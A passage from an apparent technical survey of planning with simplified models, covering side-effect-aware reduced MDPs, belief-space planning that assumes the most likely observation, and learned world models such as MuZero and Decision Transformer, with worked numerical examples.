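| Sailing | 76–99.8% | 40–90% | 72–97% |

The researchers conclude that the mixed model does not significantly reduce the time savings, but that depends on what one compares. On Ring-5, determinization saved 99.55% of the time and the mixed model saved 94.35%, but the mixed model took more than 12 times as long. On two other problems, the mixed model was slightly faster than determinization, perhaps because the agent had to replan less often.

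### Preparedness and harm

The count of unprepared states does not measure how much damage an outcome does. Suppose each slide into the street adds a cost of K, and the robot then continues from where it was. The robot slides once on average in a trip of ten fast steps, so that trip has an expected cost of 10 + K. A trip of twenty slow steps has an expected cost of 20 + 0.4K. With the full model, the planner chooses the slow trip if K is above about 16.7.

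With K = 10, the planner still chooses the fast trip, at a cost of 20 rather than 24. The robot enters the street just as often as it would with the determinization, but now it has an action ready each time. The count of negative side effects falls from one per trip to zero, while the number of slides stays the same. With K = 30, the robot slows down and slides less often, but the count is still zero. Similarly, a count of zero in the charging domain doesn't mean that every owner got the required charge.

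The three domains are also a weak test of whether replanning is dangerous. A parked car is not harmed while its computer replans. The features for sailing and the racetrack both included whether the agent was moving away from the goal, and those for the racetrack also included walls and potholes. These features mostly indicate that the agent is in a bad position, rather than that it would be dangerous to stop and replan there. The experiments support the claim that extra detail near bad states produces better plans, but they don't show how much harm an agent suffers while it waits for a new plan, because none of the three measures (unprepared states, cost and planning time) records it.

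Both of the simpler models in the comparison had k = 0. With k = 1, the robot would also have an action ready after its first slide, without anyone having to mark the street as unsafe. But it would also need to prepare for every other first exception, including harmless ones. The mixed model could therefore be faster than a k = 1 model when a problem has many harmless exceptions and few dangerous ones, but the paper doesn't test this.

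The largest practical limitation is that a person must specify what makes a state unsafe. Saisubramanian's summary of her thesis work, *Adaptive Modeling for Risk-Aware Decision Making* (2019), defines a risk-aware model as one that fully accounts for a known set of risks. If the designer of the sidewalk robot marks the street but forgets a railway crossing, the planner treats the crossing as a safe place to replan. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest learning the unsafe states from sampled problems or from human demonstrations. They also want a classifier to separate harmful side effects from harmless ones.

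### Charging for ignored outcomes

The 2018 paper proposed another remedy, which leaves the outcomes out but adds their effect to the cost of the action. Let V\*(s) be the optimal expected cost from state s in the full model, and Q\*(s,a) the expected cost of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The adjusted cost is:

C′(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − Σ T′(s,a,s′) V\*(s′), where the sum runs over the outcomes the reduced model keeps

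In the climber problem, the determinization keeps only the safe landing, where the remaining cost is zero, so the adjusted cost of climbing down alone equals its true expected cost. This is 201 when the penalty for death is 500, so the planner calls for help even though its model still contains no fall. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that this adjustment always leads to the optimal action as long as the goal is still reachable in the reduced model.

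The formula can give negative costs. If the model kept the fall instead of the safe landing, the adjusted cost of climbing would be 201 − 500 = −299. Negative costs can cause the same trouble with cycles as in CoGNeRe's searches.

A more basic difficulty is that the formula uses the optimal values, which the planner could obtain only by solving the full problem, as it is trying to avoid doing. The researchers therefore solve small sample problems exactly and learn to predict the adjusted costs from state features. In the sailing domain, a 0/1 model with these approximate costs was almost optimal on most problems and kept the time savings.

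An adjusted cost could make the sidewalk robot slow down, but if it slid into the street anyway, its plan would still have no action for being there. Keeping the slide in the model as an extra outcome provides that action and also lets the planner account for the risk of sliding.

In *Adaptive Outcome Selection for Planning With Reduced Models* (2019; abstract in UMass' *Research*), Saisubramanian and Zilberstein measure the impact of a reduction from the values of the outcomes it ignores, and use this measure to decide where a 0/1 model needs full detail. Such a rule can account for severity. For example, a 10% chance of an extra cost of 100 adds 10 to the expected cost, while a 30% chance of an extra cost of 1 adds only 0.3. If someone had marked both outcomes, the 0.25 threshold would keep the second and drop the first. But the planner now needs good estimates of the values, and it may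 still drop an outcome whose cost it underestimates.

### Having something to do while replanning

Replanning in an unsafe state is less of a problem if the agent has a reasonable action to take in the meantime. Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, in *Solving Markov Decision Processes with Partial State Abstractions*, describe a planner with such a fallback. It simplifies states instead of outcomes, merging groups of similar states into abstract ones. It first solves this coarse model. When the agent enters a new abstract state, the planner restores full detail there and in other states that seem important, then solves the problem again. If the planner runs out of time or the agent loses its connection, the agent follows the coarse policy.

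They tested this on a simulated satellite that photographs five places on Earth under changing weather. The full model had 45,927 states and the coarse one had 672. Solving each partly detailed model took less than 1% of the time needed to solve the full model.

The fallback action may still be poor, because merging states averages their risks. Suppose an abstract state covers nine positions, and an action is dangerous in only one of them, with probability 0.9. If the model gives all nine positions equal weight, the danger has a probability of 0.1 in the abstract state, and the model no longer records which position it came from. The coarse policy is therefore too cautious in eight positions and not cautious enough in the ninth.

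UMass also lists *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2022), in which Svegliato and colleagues run one process for the task and others that each watch for a particular safety concern. Another component resolves conflicts between their recommendations. The team tested the system on a simulated planetary rover. On the sidewalk robot, a safety process could steer back to the curb while the main planner was still working, even if the main planner's model left out the slide. Someone would still have to anticipate that the robot might end up in the street.

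*POrTAL*, from December 2025, also uses determinization and a classical planner, but it criticizes FF-Replan for starting from scratch when an assumption fails and for producing plans that do not improve with more computing time. It objects to replanning because of the wasted movement, rather than the danger of the place where the robot has to stop.

### A wider definition of side effects

The 2019 definition of negative side effects covers harmful outcomes that the full model contains but the reduced model omits. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's later work applies the term to harm that no version of the agent's model contains. Their 2022 paper with Ece Kamar, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, defines negative side effects as "undesirable, unmodeled effects of agent actions on the environment" in an abstract listed by UMass.

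A 0/1 model cannot prevent harm of this kind, so the 2022 paper proposes two ways to use information from outside the model. In one, the agent learns a penalty for side effects from human feedback or its own exploration. Its assigned task still comes first, but the designer limits how much performance it may give up to avoid side effects. In the other, a person makes small changes to the environment, such as putting up a low barrier along the curb for the sidewalk robot.

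Both approaches rely on people being willing to help. Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein asked 183 people in 2021 about side effects of a robot vacuum cleaner and an autonomous vehicle. Respondents said they would tolerate side effects that did not threaten safety, although they wanted as few as possible. They were willing to give feedback and rearrange their surroundings, but said they would lose trust in a system that did not improve over time. Survey answers may overstate how much effort people would make with a real machine.

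By 2024, the laboratory had extended the definition to groups of agents. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues study agents that each do their own task well but cause harm together. For instance, two delivery robots might each leave enough room in a corridor but block it when they stop side by side. The researchers' method uses models of human feedback to learn which combinations to avoid. In two test domains, it caused fewer side effects than methods in which the agents did not coordinate.

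## Robot planning that assumes the most likely observation

Most of the planners described so far require the agent's current state as input before they can choose an action. A robot often has only noisy sensor readings, which may show, for example, that it is near a doorway but not whether it is lined up with the opening. A common way to plan for such a robot is to determinize the readings: the planner assumes that each future reading will be the one it predicts is most likely.

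### Planning over beliefs

A robot with imperfect sensors has only a belief state to plan with. After taking action a and getting reading z, it updates this probability distribution, b, with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(z | s′) Σₛ T(s,a,s′) b(s)

The sum predicts where the action has led, and P(z | s′) then gives more weight to the states in which the reading was likely. This kind of problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It becomes an ordinary MDP if the planner treats each belief as a state. The planner can then account for the benefit of an action that only provides information, because that action leads to a more certain belief.

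Planning is difficult because every possible reading leads to a different belief. If a sensor can return ten readings, a fixed sequence of five actions can end in 100,000 different beliefs. A range finder that measures distance on a continuous scale has infinitely many possible readings at every step.

### Assuming the expected reading

In 2010, Platt, Tedrake and colleagues, in *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations*, proposed a way to avoid this branching. Their planner represents the belief as a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean (the best estimate of the state) and a variance (or, in several dimensions, a covariance matrix). It works out the effect of each action with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for updating Gaussian beliefs:

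1. Predict where the action would take the robot if the current estimate were exactly right.
2. Assume that the sensor returns the reading expected at that position.
3. Leave the mean at the predicted position, since the reading agrees with the prediction.
4. Reduce the variance according to the sensor's accuracy there.

The last step works because the new variance in a Kalman filter depends on the sensor's accuracy, not on the reading. Each sequence of actions now leads to only one sequence of beliefs, so an ordinary trajectory optimizer can search for a good path. The cost function penalizes uncertainty at the end of the path, so the planner, unlike QMDP, accounts for the benefit of visiting places where the sensor works well.

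During execution, the robot updates its belief with the real readings. A feedback controller corrects small deviations, and the robot replans if the belief's mean moves further than a set distance from the planned path. Platt and colleagues describe this as the determinize-and-replan approach of FF-Replan applied to POMDPs.

They prove that the robot will need only a finite number of new plans. A reading can shift the estimate a long way only if the filter gives it a lot of weight, and such a reading also reduces the variance. Each reading that forces a replan therefore reduces the variance by at least some minimum amount, until no reading can push the estimate off the path. The proof assumes that the result of each action is certain, that readings are bounded and that the planner always finds a plan. Gaussian noise has no strict bound, so the assumption about readings holds only approximately.

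### The light-dark and laser experiments

Platt and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the light-dark problem, a robot on a plane has to reach the origin but doesn't know its own exact position. Its position sensor works better in the light, and the variance of the sensor noise is ½(5 − x)², where x is the horizontal coordinate. The variance is 12.5 at the goal, 4.5 at x = 2, where the robot believes it starts, and zero at x = 5.

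The planned path leads away from the goal to x = 5, stays there for a while and then returns. In the test, the robot's position estimate was (2, 2), but it was really at (2.5, 0). It corrected this error as it moved into the light and then followed a nearly straight line to the goal. A simpler controller, based on a linear approximation of the belief updates, also steered the robot toward the light but overshot to x = 6.

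In the other simulation, a robot hand with a laser range finder had to find a round puck and stop in front of it. The planner moved the hand to the distance at which the laser was most accurate and made it scan up and down before approaching the puck. Each reading gave one distance, but the puck's position had two unknown coordinates, so scanning reduced the uncertainty in one direction at a time. The robot's initial error about the puck's position persisted until the hand was in front of the puck and the scan corrected the error.

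Both experiments show that a planner can assume the most likely observation and still plan actions to gather information. Platt and colleagues did not compare the method with a planner that allowed for other observations, so the experiments don't show how much performance the planner loses by making this assumption.

### One Kalman update

Suppose a robot estimates that it is 10 meters along a corridor, with a variance of 4, and is about to use a position sensor with a noise variance of 1. The filter first calculates the weight of the reading, called the Kalman gain:

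K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

The new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, whatever the sensor reads. The new mean is 10 + 0.8(z − 10), which depends on the reading z. Before the robot takes the reading, z − 10 has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so the new mean has a variance of 0.8² × 5 = 3.2.

| Quantity after the reading | Planner's assumption | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the belief | 0.8 | 0.8 |
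| Variance of the shift in the mean | 0 | 3.2 |

The planner correctly predicts how certain the robot will be, but it assumes that the reading will not shift the robot's estimate. The estimate actually moves by more than a meter about 58% of the time and by more than two meters about 26% of the time. The two variances in the last column add up to the original 4, so a more informative reading leaves less uncertainty but shifts the estimate more. The planner therefore ignores the largest shifts in the places where it expects the most informative readings.

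Platt and colleagues include the shift in their equations as a Gaussian noise term, but their trajectory optimizer plans as if this noise were zero.

### Plans that should depend on the reading

A planner that makes this assumption also has no reason to prepare for other observations. Suppose a repair robot has to inspect a machine on the far side of a factory. The machine needs part A with probability 0.6 and part B with probability 0.4, and the robot can't tell which until it gets there. Carrying both parts costs 1 extra, while going back for the other part costs 20. The planner assumes that the inspection will show a need for part A, so the robot takes only that part. It has to go back 40% of the time, which adds an average of 8 to the cost of each job.

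This is the same mistake as in most-likely-outcome determinization, and replanning fixes it here only because the wrong part causes at most a delay. Platt and colleagues acknowledge that determinize-and-replan methods cannot hedge against unlikely outcomes with very high or very low value.

### When the ignored noise makes no difference

A planner can ignore the noise and still choose the best actions when the system is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. The best action is then the one that would be best if the current estimate were exactly right, a property called certainty equivalence. Platt and colleagues prove that their feedback controller is optimal in this case.

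A one-step example shows why. Let x be the robot's distance from its target. An action u changes this distance to x + u, and the cost is (x + u)² + u². If the robot's estimate of x after the reading is m, with variance 0.8, the expected cost is:

(m + u)² + 0.8 + u²

The best action is u = −m/2, which doesn't depend on the variance. With that action, the expected cost is m²/2 + 0.8. Before the reading, m is uncertain, with mean m₀ and variance 3.2, which adds 3.2/2 = 1.6 to the expected cost. The planner leaves out this 1.6, so it underestimates the cost. But the amount is the same for every m₀, so the omission doesn't change which earlier action looks best.

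This argument holds only if the sensor is equally accurate everywhere. If accuracy depends on position, as in the light-dark problem, the amount the planner omits depends on where the robot goes. Suppose a detour to a brighter place would reduce the variance after the reading from 0.8 to 0.4. The planner calculates a saving of 0.4. But the variance of the shift would rise from 3.2 to 3.6, adding 0.2 to the cost, so the real saving is only 0.2. If the detour costs 0.3, the planner takes it and loses 0.1 on average. Certainty equivalence thus holds when the robot can't affect how much it learns, but researchers developed belief-space planning largely for problems where it can.

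Obstacles violate the requirement that the cost be quadratic. Suppose the robot in the corridor plans to take its reading at an estimated 3 meters from the top of a staircase. If the planner checks for falls using the belief it predicts after the reading, which has a variance of 0.8, it calculates a probability of about 0.04% that the robot is already past the edge. The correct figure is 6.7%, because the reading improves the estimate of the robot's position without moving the robot. The planner ignores the readings that would show the robot to be much closer to the edge than planned.

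The Gaussian assumption fails when the robot has several separate hypotheses. A robot that could be facing either of two identical doors would have a Gaussian belief centered on the wall between them. In *Efficient planning in non-Gaussian belief spaces and its application to robot grasping* (2011), Platt, Kaelbling and colleagues tested their 2010 method on such a problem, in which a robot arm had to use a laser to find the gap between two boxes. The Kalman filter moved its estimate in the wrong direction while its variance shrank, so the robot became confident in a wrong position.

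### Testing a hypothesis against its rivals

The 2011 paper replaces the Gaussian belief with a more detailed one, such as a grid of probabilities, and plans with a small sample of states:

1. Choose the most probable state as the hypothesis.
2. Sample other states that are also reasonably probable.
3. Find actions that would reach the goal if the hypothesis were true and would produce clearly different readings if one of the other states were true.
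4. Carry out the actions, updating the full belief, and replan if it departs too far from the planned one.

Each rival state adds a penalty of e^(−Φ) to a plan, where Φ measures how much the rival's readings would differ from those expected under the hypothesis. The penalty is 1 for a rival that would produce identical readings and 0.05 for one with Φ = 3.

The planner still assumes that it will get the readings the hypothesis predicts. This assumption does less harm than before because the plan tests the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, the readings count against it, and the planner picks a new one.

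*Non-Gaussian Belief Space Planning* (Platt, Kaelbling and colleagues, 2012) turns this into a convergence argument. If a plan's cost (the average over the samples) is below 1, its readings can distinguish the hypothesis from at least one rival. The paper shows that such a plan can be expected to increase the probability of the region around the true state, whatever that state is. If every plan's cost stays below some fixed limit less than 1, the increase is at least a fixed factor each time, so the robot eventually becomes as confident as the designer requires that it has reached the goal. The argument works with as few as two samples, including the hypothesis.

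The proof requires the planner to find a low-cost plan every time and the robot to update its belief exactly. Platt and colleagues expect robots will rarely meet the second condition in practice, but a coarse grid of 62,500 cells was accurate enough in a simulated search for two boxes. The arm made 14 new plans in the run they describe. Planning with 36 samples gave better results than planning with two, but most of the improvement came from the first few extra samples.

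The 2011 paper also reports tests on a real two-armed robot, with 12 trials in which the boxes could be apart and 12 in which they touched. The robot located the target box to within 2 centimeters every time. It generally needed 100 to 200 belief updates when the boxes touched and fewer than 100 otherwise. In one trial, it expected a 10-centimeter gap and began to scan for it. When the readings showed no gap, it replanned and pushed one box aside to create one. The other box moved in an unexpected way, so the robot replanned again and scanned the new gap.

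The convergence argument gives no upper bound on the damage a robot might do before it finds the true state. The 2011 paper notes that the method ignores the need for caution while gathering information.

### Planning without the assumption

Other researchers kept the Gaussian belief and put the random shift back into the plan. Van den Berg, Patil and Alterovitz (2012), in *Motion Planning under Uncertainty using Iterative Local Optimization in Belief Space*, start with a rough path and calculate a policy for beliefs near it. The policy tells the robot how to adjust its motion after each reading. The calculation includes the variance of the shift, which was 3.2 in the corridor example, and its effect on later costs. The planner then follows the policy to get a better path and repeats until the path stops improving.

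To measure the effect of the assumption, they removed the terms for the random shift from their planner and compared the two versions on a light-dark problem with obstacles, using 100 random starting paths. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Most likely readings only | Random shift included |
|---|---|---|
| Cost predicted by the planner | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| Expected cost with random readings | 23.1 | 21.3 |
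| Collisions in 10,000 simulated runs | 324 | 252 |

The planner that assumed the most likely observation predicted a lower cost than the version that included the random shift, but it produced a worse policy. Its true expected cost was 31% higher than it predicted. Including the random shift reduced the expected cost by about 8% and collisions by about 22%. In one example, the planner that made the assumption did not send the robot all the way to the best light, and its path had an expected cost of 24.4, compared with 16.9 for the version that included the shift.

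From some starting paths, however, the version with the assumption found the better policy, probably because each version improves its path only locally and can settle on a different solution. Van den Berg and colleagues conclude that the assumption may do fairly limited harm in some applications. They see no reason to make it in their method, because it doesn't improve how computing time grows with the size of the problem. They accept that planning may depend on the assumption when beliefs are not Gaussian. Their own method needs Gaussian beliefs and smooth sensor models, so it doesn't solve the problem of the two identical doors.

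### Combining tasks and motions

Household robots have to choose a sequence of tasks, such as opening a cupboard and picking up a cup, and the movements for each task. In *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space* (2013), Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez use sets of beliefs as goals and subgoals. A subgoal might be to know a cup's position accurately enough to grasp it, so the robot may need to look first. They demonstrated the system in simulation and on a real PR2 robot.

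In a related paper, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez represent uncertainty about the present with a belief state. They handle uncertainty about the future by planning with an approximate deterministic model, monitoring execution closely and replanning when necessary. In 2015, Hadfield-Menell and others built a modular version that represents the belief as a set of particles, or sampled possible worlds.

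*Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds on both systems but changes their assumption that the robot will get the most likely observation. That assumption causes a problem in searches. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of six rooms. When the robot looks into the first room, the most likely result is that it sees nothing, with probability 5/6. A planner that assumes this result can become certain of the object's location only by ruling out the rooms where it isn't, so it plans a long tour.

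Christoffersen and colleagues instead assume the sensor reading that the most likely state would produce. Their planner picks a likely room, expects to find the object there and replans if the room is empty. Each plan is shorter, but the robot may need more of them. They prove a limit on the number of replans for searches in which the object stays still and the sensor makes no errors. If every plan checks at least a fraction δ of the initial probability, the robot needs at most about 1/δ replans. For their planner, δ is 1/6.

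The proof does not cover searches in which checking one place makes another inaccessible, such as when a door locks behind the robot. The researchers also trained a neural network to imitate the planner in a simulated scavenger hunt. The network succeeded in more than 90% of trials, compared with at most 5% for reinforcement learning, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the changed assumption.

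### Current alternatives

*iX-BSP* (2021) describes the original assumption as very common and says that it greatly reduces computation but worsens performance. Some newer planners keep the general scheme. The planner in *Seeing is Believing* (2025), for example, makes partial plans during execution and replans after unanticipated observations, because a complete policy would cover many beliefs that the robot never reaches.

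Other planners let a plan branch but limit the number of branches. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) presents two versions. For continuous control, all the branches share the same first movements, after which the planner assumes, much like QMDP, that the robot will know the true state. The shared part lasts until the next scheduled replan, so the robot never executes a movement that depends on this knowledge. For combined task and motion planning, the tree can branch several times according to what the robot observes.

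Grouping sensor readings also keeps the planning tree small. In *POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (2026), the planner branches on a few properties that the robot might infer from its sensor data. After each real measurement, the robot updates its belief with the full data, so the simplification affects only the plan. *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (2026) uses observation probabilities estimated from recorded examples to plan which object to grasp or whether to defer.

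Planners also usually assume that their estimation error averages zero, and predict only its spread. In *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations*, Donley and Moore (2026) study an aircraft landing on a ship's deck with intermittent position corrections. Their planner also predicts the average error, using information that the estimator doesn't have, and accounts for the chance that a correction won't arrive. For times more than two seconds ahead, its error predictions were within a factor of 1.3, while a planner that predicted only the spread underestimated the error by a factor of 5.7. In 16 paired simulated landings, the new planner reduced the median final task score from 1.60 to 0.99, where lower is better. The sample is small, and the comparison tests the assumption of zero average error rather than that of the most likely reading.

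## Learned models that predict a single future

In most of the planners described so far, a person wrote the model and the planner then dropped some of its outcomes. Engineers build a learned model, often called a world model, by training a neural network on recordings of past actions and what happened after them. The network predicts the next state, and a planner searches using these predictions. If the network can give only one prediction for each action, it leaves out the other outcomes, although nobody decided to drop them.

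### Averages and typical cases

Suppose a ball rolls toward a post and passes it on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Let −1 be the position on the left, 1 the position on the right, and 0 the middle of the post. The usual training method minimizes the average squared difference between prediction and recording. If the network predicts position c, that average is:

½(c + 1)² + ½(c − 1)² = c² + 1

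The error is smallest at c = 0, so the network learns to predict that the ball will go through the post. Always predicting the left side would be exactly right half the time but would raise the error from 1 to 2. More recordings of the ball do not help, because they only bring the prediction closer to zero.

*Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) gives the general result that training on squared error produces the mean of the possible futures, and training on absolute error produces the median. If the ball goes left (−1) 70% of the time and right (+1) otherwise, the mean is −0.4, which may still be inside the post, and the median is −1. Absolute error therefore gives the same answer here as most-likely-outcome determinization. In a whole image, however, each pixel has its own median, and the combination may not match any real image. According to the paper, most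 existing latent-space world models, which predict a compressed description of a scene, still use deterministic predictors trained on these kinds of error.

Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, saw the effect in videos of an agent moving through a 3D maze. Each model received the first 16 frames of a video and predicted the rest, up to frame 128. The researchers drew 1,000 predictions from each model and kept the one closest to the real video. A deterministic network did significantly worse than every model that could generate varied futures. The researchers attribute this to the network predicting the mean. The measure favors varied predictions, since a deterministic network makes the same prediction 1,000 times, but variety is also useful to a planner that must account for what might happen.

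A planner with a single-prediction model behaves much like one that has determinized its problem. If a robot has to cross behind the post, its model predicts that both sides will be free, but the ball will be in its way half the time, whichever side it picks. If the robot replans as soon as its camera shows the ball turning, it may still have time to move.

A planner that has determinized an MDP can recover a missing outcome by returning to the full model, as the mixed reduced models did near unsafe states, but the ball's network has no fuller model to return to. Engineers can train a different kind of network on the same recordings if these show the ball passing on both sides. If every recording happens to show it passing on the left, someone has to record more, because no training method can recover the other path from that data.

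### How MuZero searches

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model without being told the rules of the game. It does not predict images or board positions, only what the search needs:

1. A network converts the current observation into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no prescribed meaning.
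2. A second network takes a hidden state and an action, and gives the next hidden state and the reward.
3. A third estimates which actions look promising in a hidden state and how much reward will follow.
4. The planner applies these networks repeatedly to build a tree of action sequences, concentrating on the promising ones, and uses the values it finds deep in the tree to update its estimates for the first actions.
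5. The agent acts, observes the real result and searches again.

Each combination of hidden state and action leads to exactly one next hidden state. This does less harm than the ball example suggests, because a hidden state can carry a correct average value without representing any particular outcome. If an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, MuZero can predict a reward of 0.6, whereas the most-likely-outcome determinization would give 1. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a deterministic model can be enough to calculate correct values one step ahead, even in a random environment.

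A model that predicts a single future can undervalue a situation in which the agent's next decision should depend on what happened. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two doors has a prize worth 1. The agent sees the coin before it chooses, so the true value is 1. If the model has only one hidden state after the toss, and its training data come from players who chose at random, it values each door at 0.5 because it leaves out what the agent will learn from the coin. The planner would then prefer a sure reward of 0.7. Hindsight optimization made the opposite error with a similar pair of doors, because its planner used information the agent would not have.

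Mild randomness seems to matter little in practice. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) reports tests on Atari video games with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the one the agent chose. MuZero's mean score was 2,188% of the human level with sticky actions and 2,184% without them, and its median was 693% with them and 742% without. A repeated action usually lasts a fraction of a second, and the agent can correct for it with its next action.

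Ozair and colleagues got a very different result in chess when they treated the opponent as part of the environment. They trained the models on about 3.5 million human games and tested them against the chess program Stockfish. One version of MuZero was given both players' moves and planned over both. Another was given only its own side's moves, so the opponent's reply became a random event that the model could not represent. The second version played far worse, and more search made it play even worse. In the tireworld tests, by contrast, planners that kept every outcome failed mostly because they ran out of time.

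Ozair and colleagues attribute the decline to the unobserved replies. One possible mechanism, which they don't test, is that the model learns to predict replies that favor the player. Suppose opponents leave their queen undefended one time in 20, and the recorded players attempt a certain capture only when that happens. A model that isn't given the opponent's moves learns that the capture always wins a queen. A longer search has more chances to find such a capture and base a plan on it, much as FF-Replan could choose lucky outcomes in an all-outcomes model.

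### Chance nodes in Stochastic MuZero

Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues extended MuZero to environments with random outcomes in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022). Stochastic MuZero splits every step in two. The action first leads to an afterstate, the situation after the agent has acted but before a random outcome occurs. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls the dice. The model then gives a probability for each chance outcome, and each outcome leads to its own next state.

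The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the planner picks an action, and chance nodes, where it samples an outcome according to its learned probability.

The model learns the chance outcomes without being given them. During training, an extra network takes what happened next as input and assigns it one of a fixed set of codes. The model learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate alone. Schrittwieser's blog post on the work (2022) reports that the model learned 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and a single outcome in Go, which has no chance events.

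In Go, which doesn't need chance nodes, Stochastic MuZero played as well as the original MuZero, so adding them did no harm. In backgammon, it beat GNU Backgammon's Grandmaster setting while searching far fewer positions. GNU Backgammon looks three moves ahead, with about 20 legal moves and 21 possible rolls at each, and examines several million positions on average.

The direct comparison in a random game comes from 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together and a new tile appears in a random empty square after every move. Schrittwieser writes that Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero there. The online leaderboard *2048 On 2048* gives the paper's average scores, rounded, as 300,000 for MuZero and 500,000 for Stochastic MuZero. It also lists 500,000 for AlphaZero, a related program that had a perfect simulator of the game. The learned chance model therefore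 appears to have recovered all the points that the deterministic model lost.

Other groups found smaller benefits. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark that runs many of these algorithms in one framework, describes Stochastic MuZero as only slightly better than MuZero in random or partly observable environments. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) combined Stochastic MuZero with a search method designed for few simulations and reached an average score of 394,645, compared with about 510,000 for the original. It used only three simulations per move during training, while the original used about 100. Training with 16 or 50 simulations gave worse results. The paper suggests that the game's randomness may be responsible but leaves the question open.

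Ozair and colleagues had earlier used similar codes for the opponent's replies in chess. The codes brought the one-sided player back to the level of the version that saw both players' moves, but only when the search assumed the worst reply. Weighting replies by their learned probabilities worked less well, because the model had learned from a wide range of human players and Stockfish plays better than most of them.

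A network that can represent several outcomes may still learn to predict too few. Voelcker and colleagues show this for a family of training methods that includes MuZero's, in which the network compares the value of a predicted state with the value of the state that followed. Suppose the next state is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. A model with the correct probabilities draws its prediction independently of the real result, so half the time it is off by 1, and its average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, so training favors it even when the network could learn the correct probabilities.

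To correct this, they draw at least two predictions, estimate the variance of their values and subtract it from the error. The correct model's error then also falls to 0.25, so training no longer penalizes it. In experiments, stochastic models did better than deterministic ones in some environments.

### When luck looks like skill

Some agents learn directly from recorded episodes, without a model of the next state. The best-known method of this type, Decision Transformer (2021), trains a network to predict the recorded action from the current state and the total reward that followed, called the return. To use the network, a person specifies a high return, and the agent takes the action the network predicts.

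Suppose a risky action pays 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 5 otherwise, while a safe action always pays 1. The risky action has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. But every recorded episode with a return of 10 contains the risky action, so a request for 10 selects it every time:

P(risky | return = 10) = 1

This holds whether the risky action makes up 90% of the recordings or 1%, as long as it won at least once. With a target return of 10, the agent gets −3.5 on average. As in all-outcomes determinization, it acts as if it could choose the outcome of its action.

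Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that many standard tests hide this fault because they are deterministic or nearly so. Asking for a lower return does not always avoid it. In their gambling problem, one action always pays 1, and a gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the two actions are equally common in the data, a third of the episodes with a return of 1 come from the gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

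They prove that, with unlimited data, an agent of this type can reliably achieve its target result only if selecting episodes by that result leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Selecting episodes with a return of 10 violates this condition because it raises the risky action's win rate from 10% in the environment to 100% in the selected episodes.

Their correction, ESPER, has three stages:

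1. Sort the recorded episodes into clusters that help one network predict the agent's actions but do not help another predict what the environment does next.
2. Calculate the average return of each cluster.
3. Train the agent on these averages instead of the returns of individual episodes.

In the example, the winning and losing gambles form one cluster, with an average return of −3.5, and the safe episodes form another, with an average return of 1. The highest target return available to the agent is now 1, which it achieves by taking the safe action.

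Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the expected return of each action and uses cautious estimates for actions that are rare in the data. The highest possible average return was 1 in all three tasks.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
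| 2048, simplified | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of being unable to play in the rightmost column, and some of the data came from a player who always used that column and sometimes succeeded. The paper's text gives Decision Transformer's best average return in this game as 0.2, or 60% of games won, but its table gives 0.80. The 2048 task gave a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. When the researchers increased the data for this task from 5% to 100% of five million steps, Decision Transformer did not improve, while ESPER's results moved closer to its target returns.

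CQL solved the gambling task perfectly without any clustering, because it learns average results. The fault comes from selecting episodes by their results, so it does not affect everything an agent learns from recordings. ESPER also has weaknesses, since it needs a reasonably good prediction of what the environment does next and its clustering can vary between training runs.

### Keeping only what the agent controls

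Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER does not account for randomness in the rewards themselves. They add that two different ways of acting may have the same average return, in which case the agent learns a blend of the two. For example, it could blend passing a post on the left with passing it on the right.

Their method replaces the requested return with a learned code z that summarizes the rest of the episode. Training requires that z carry no information about luck. With h for the history, s for the state, a for the action, r for the reward and s′ for the next state, the conditions are:

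MI(r; z | h, s, a) = 0 and MI(s′; z | h, s, a) = 0

MI is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the gambling example, z is allowed to record that the agent took the risky action but not that it won, because recording the win would raise the probability of a payment of 10 from 0.1 to 1. To act, the agent samples many codes, estimates the average return of each and follows the one with the highest estimate.

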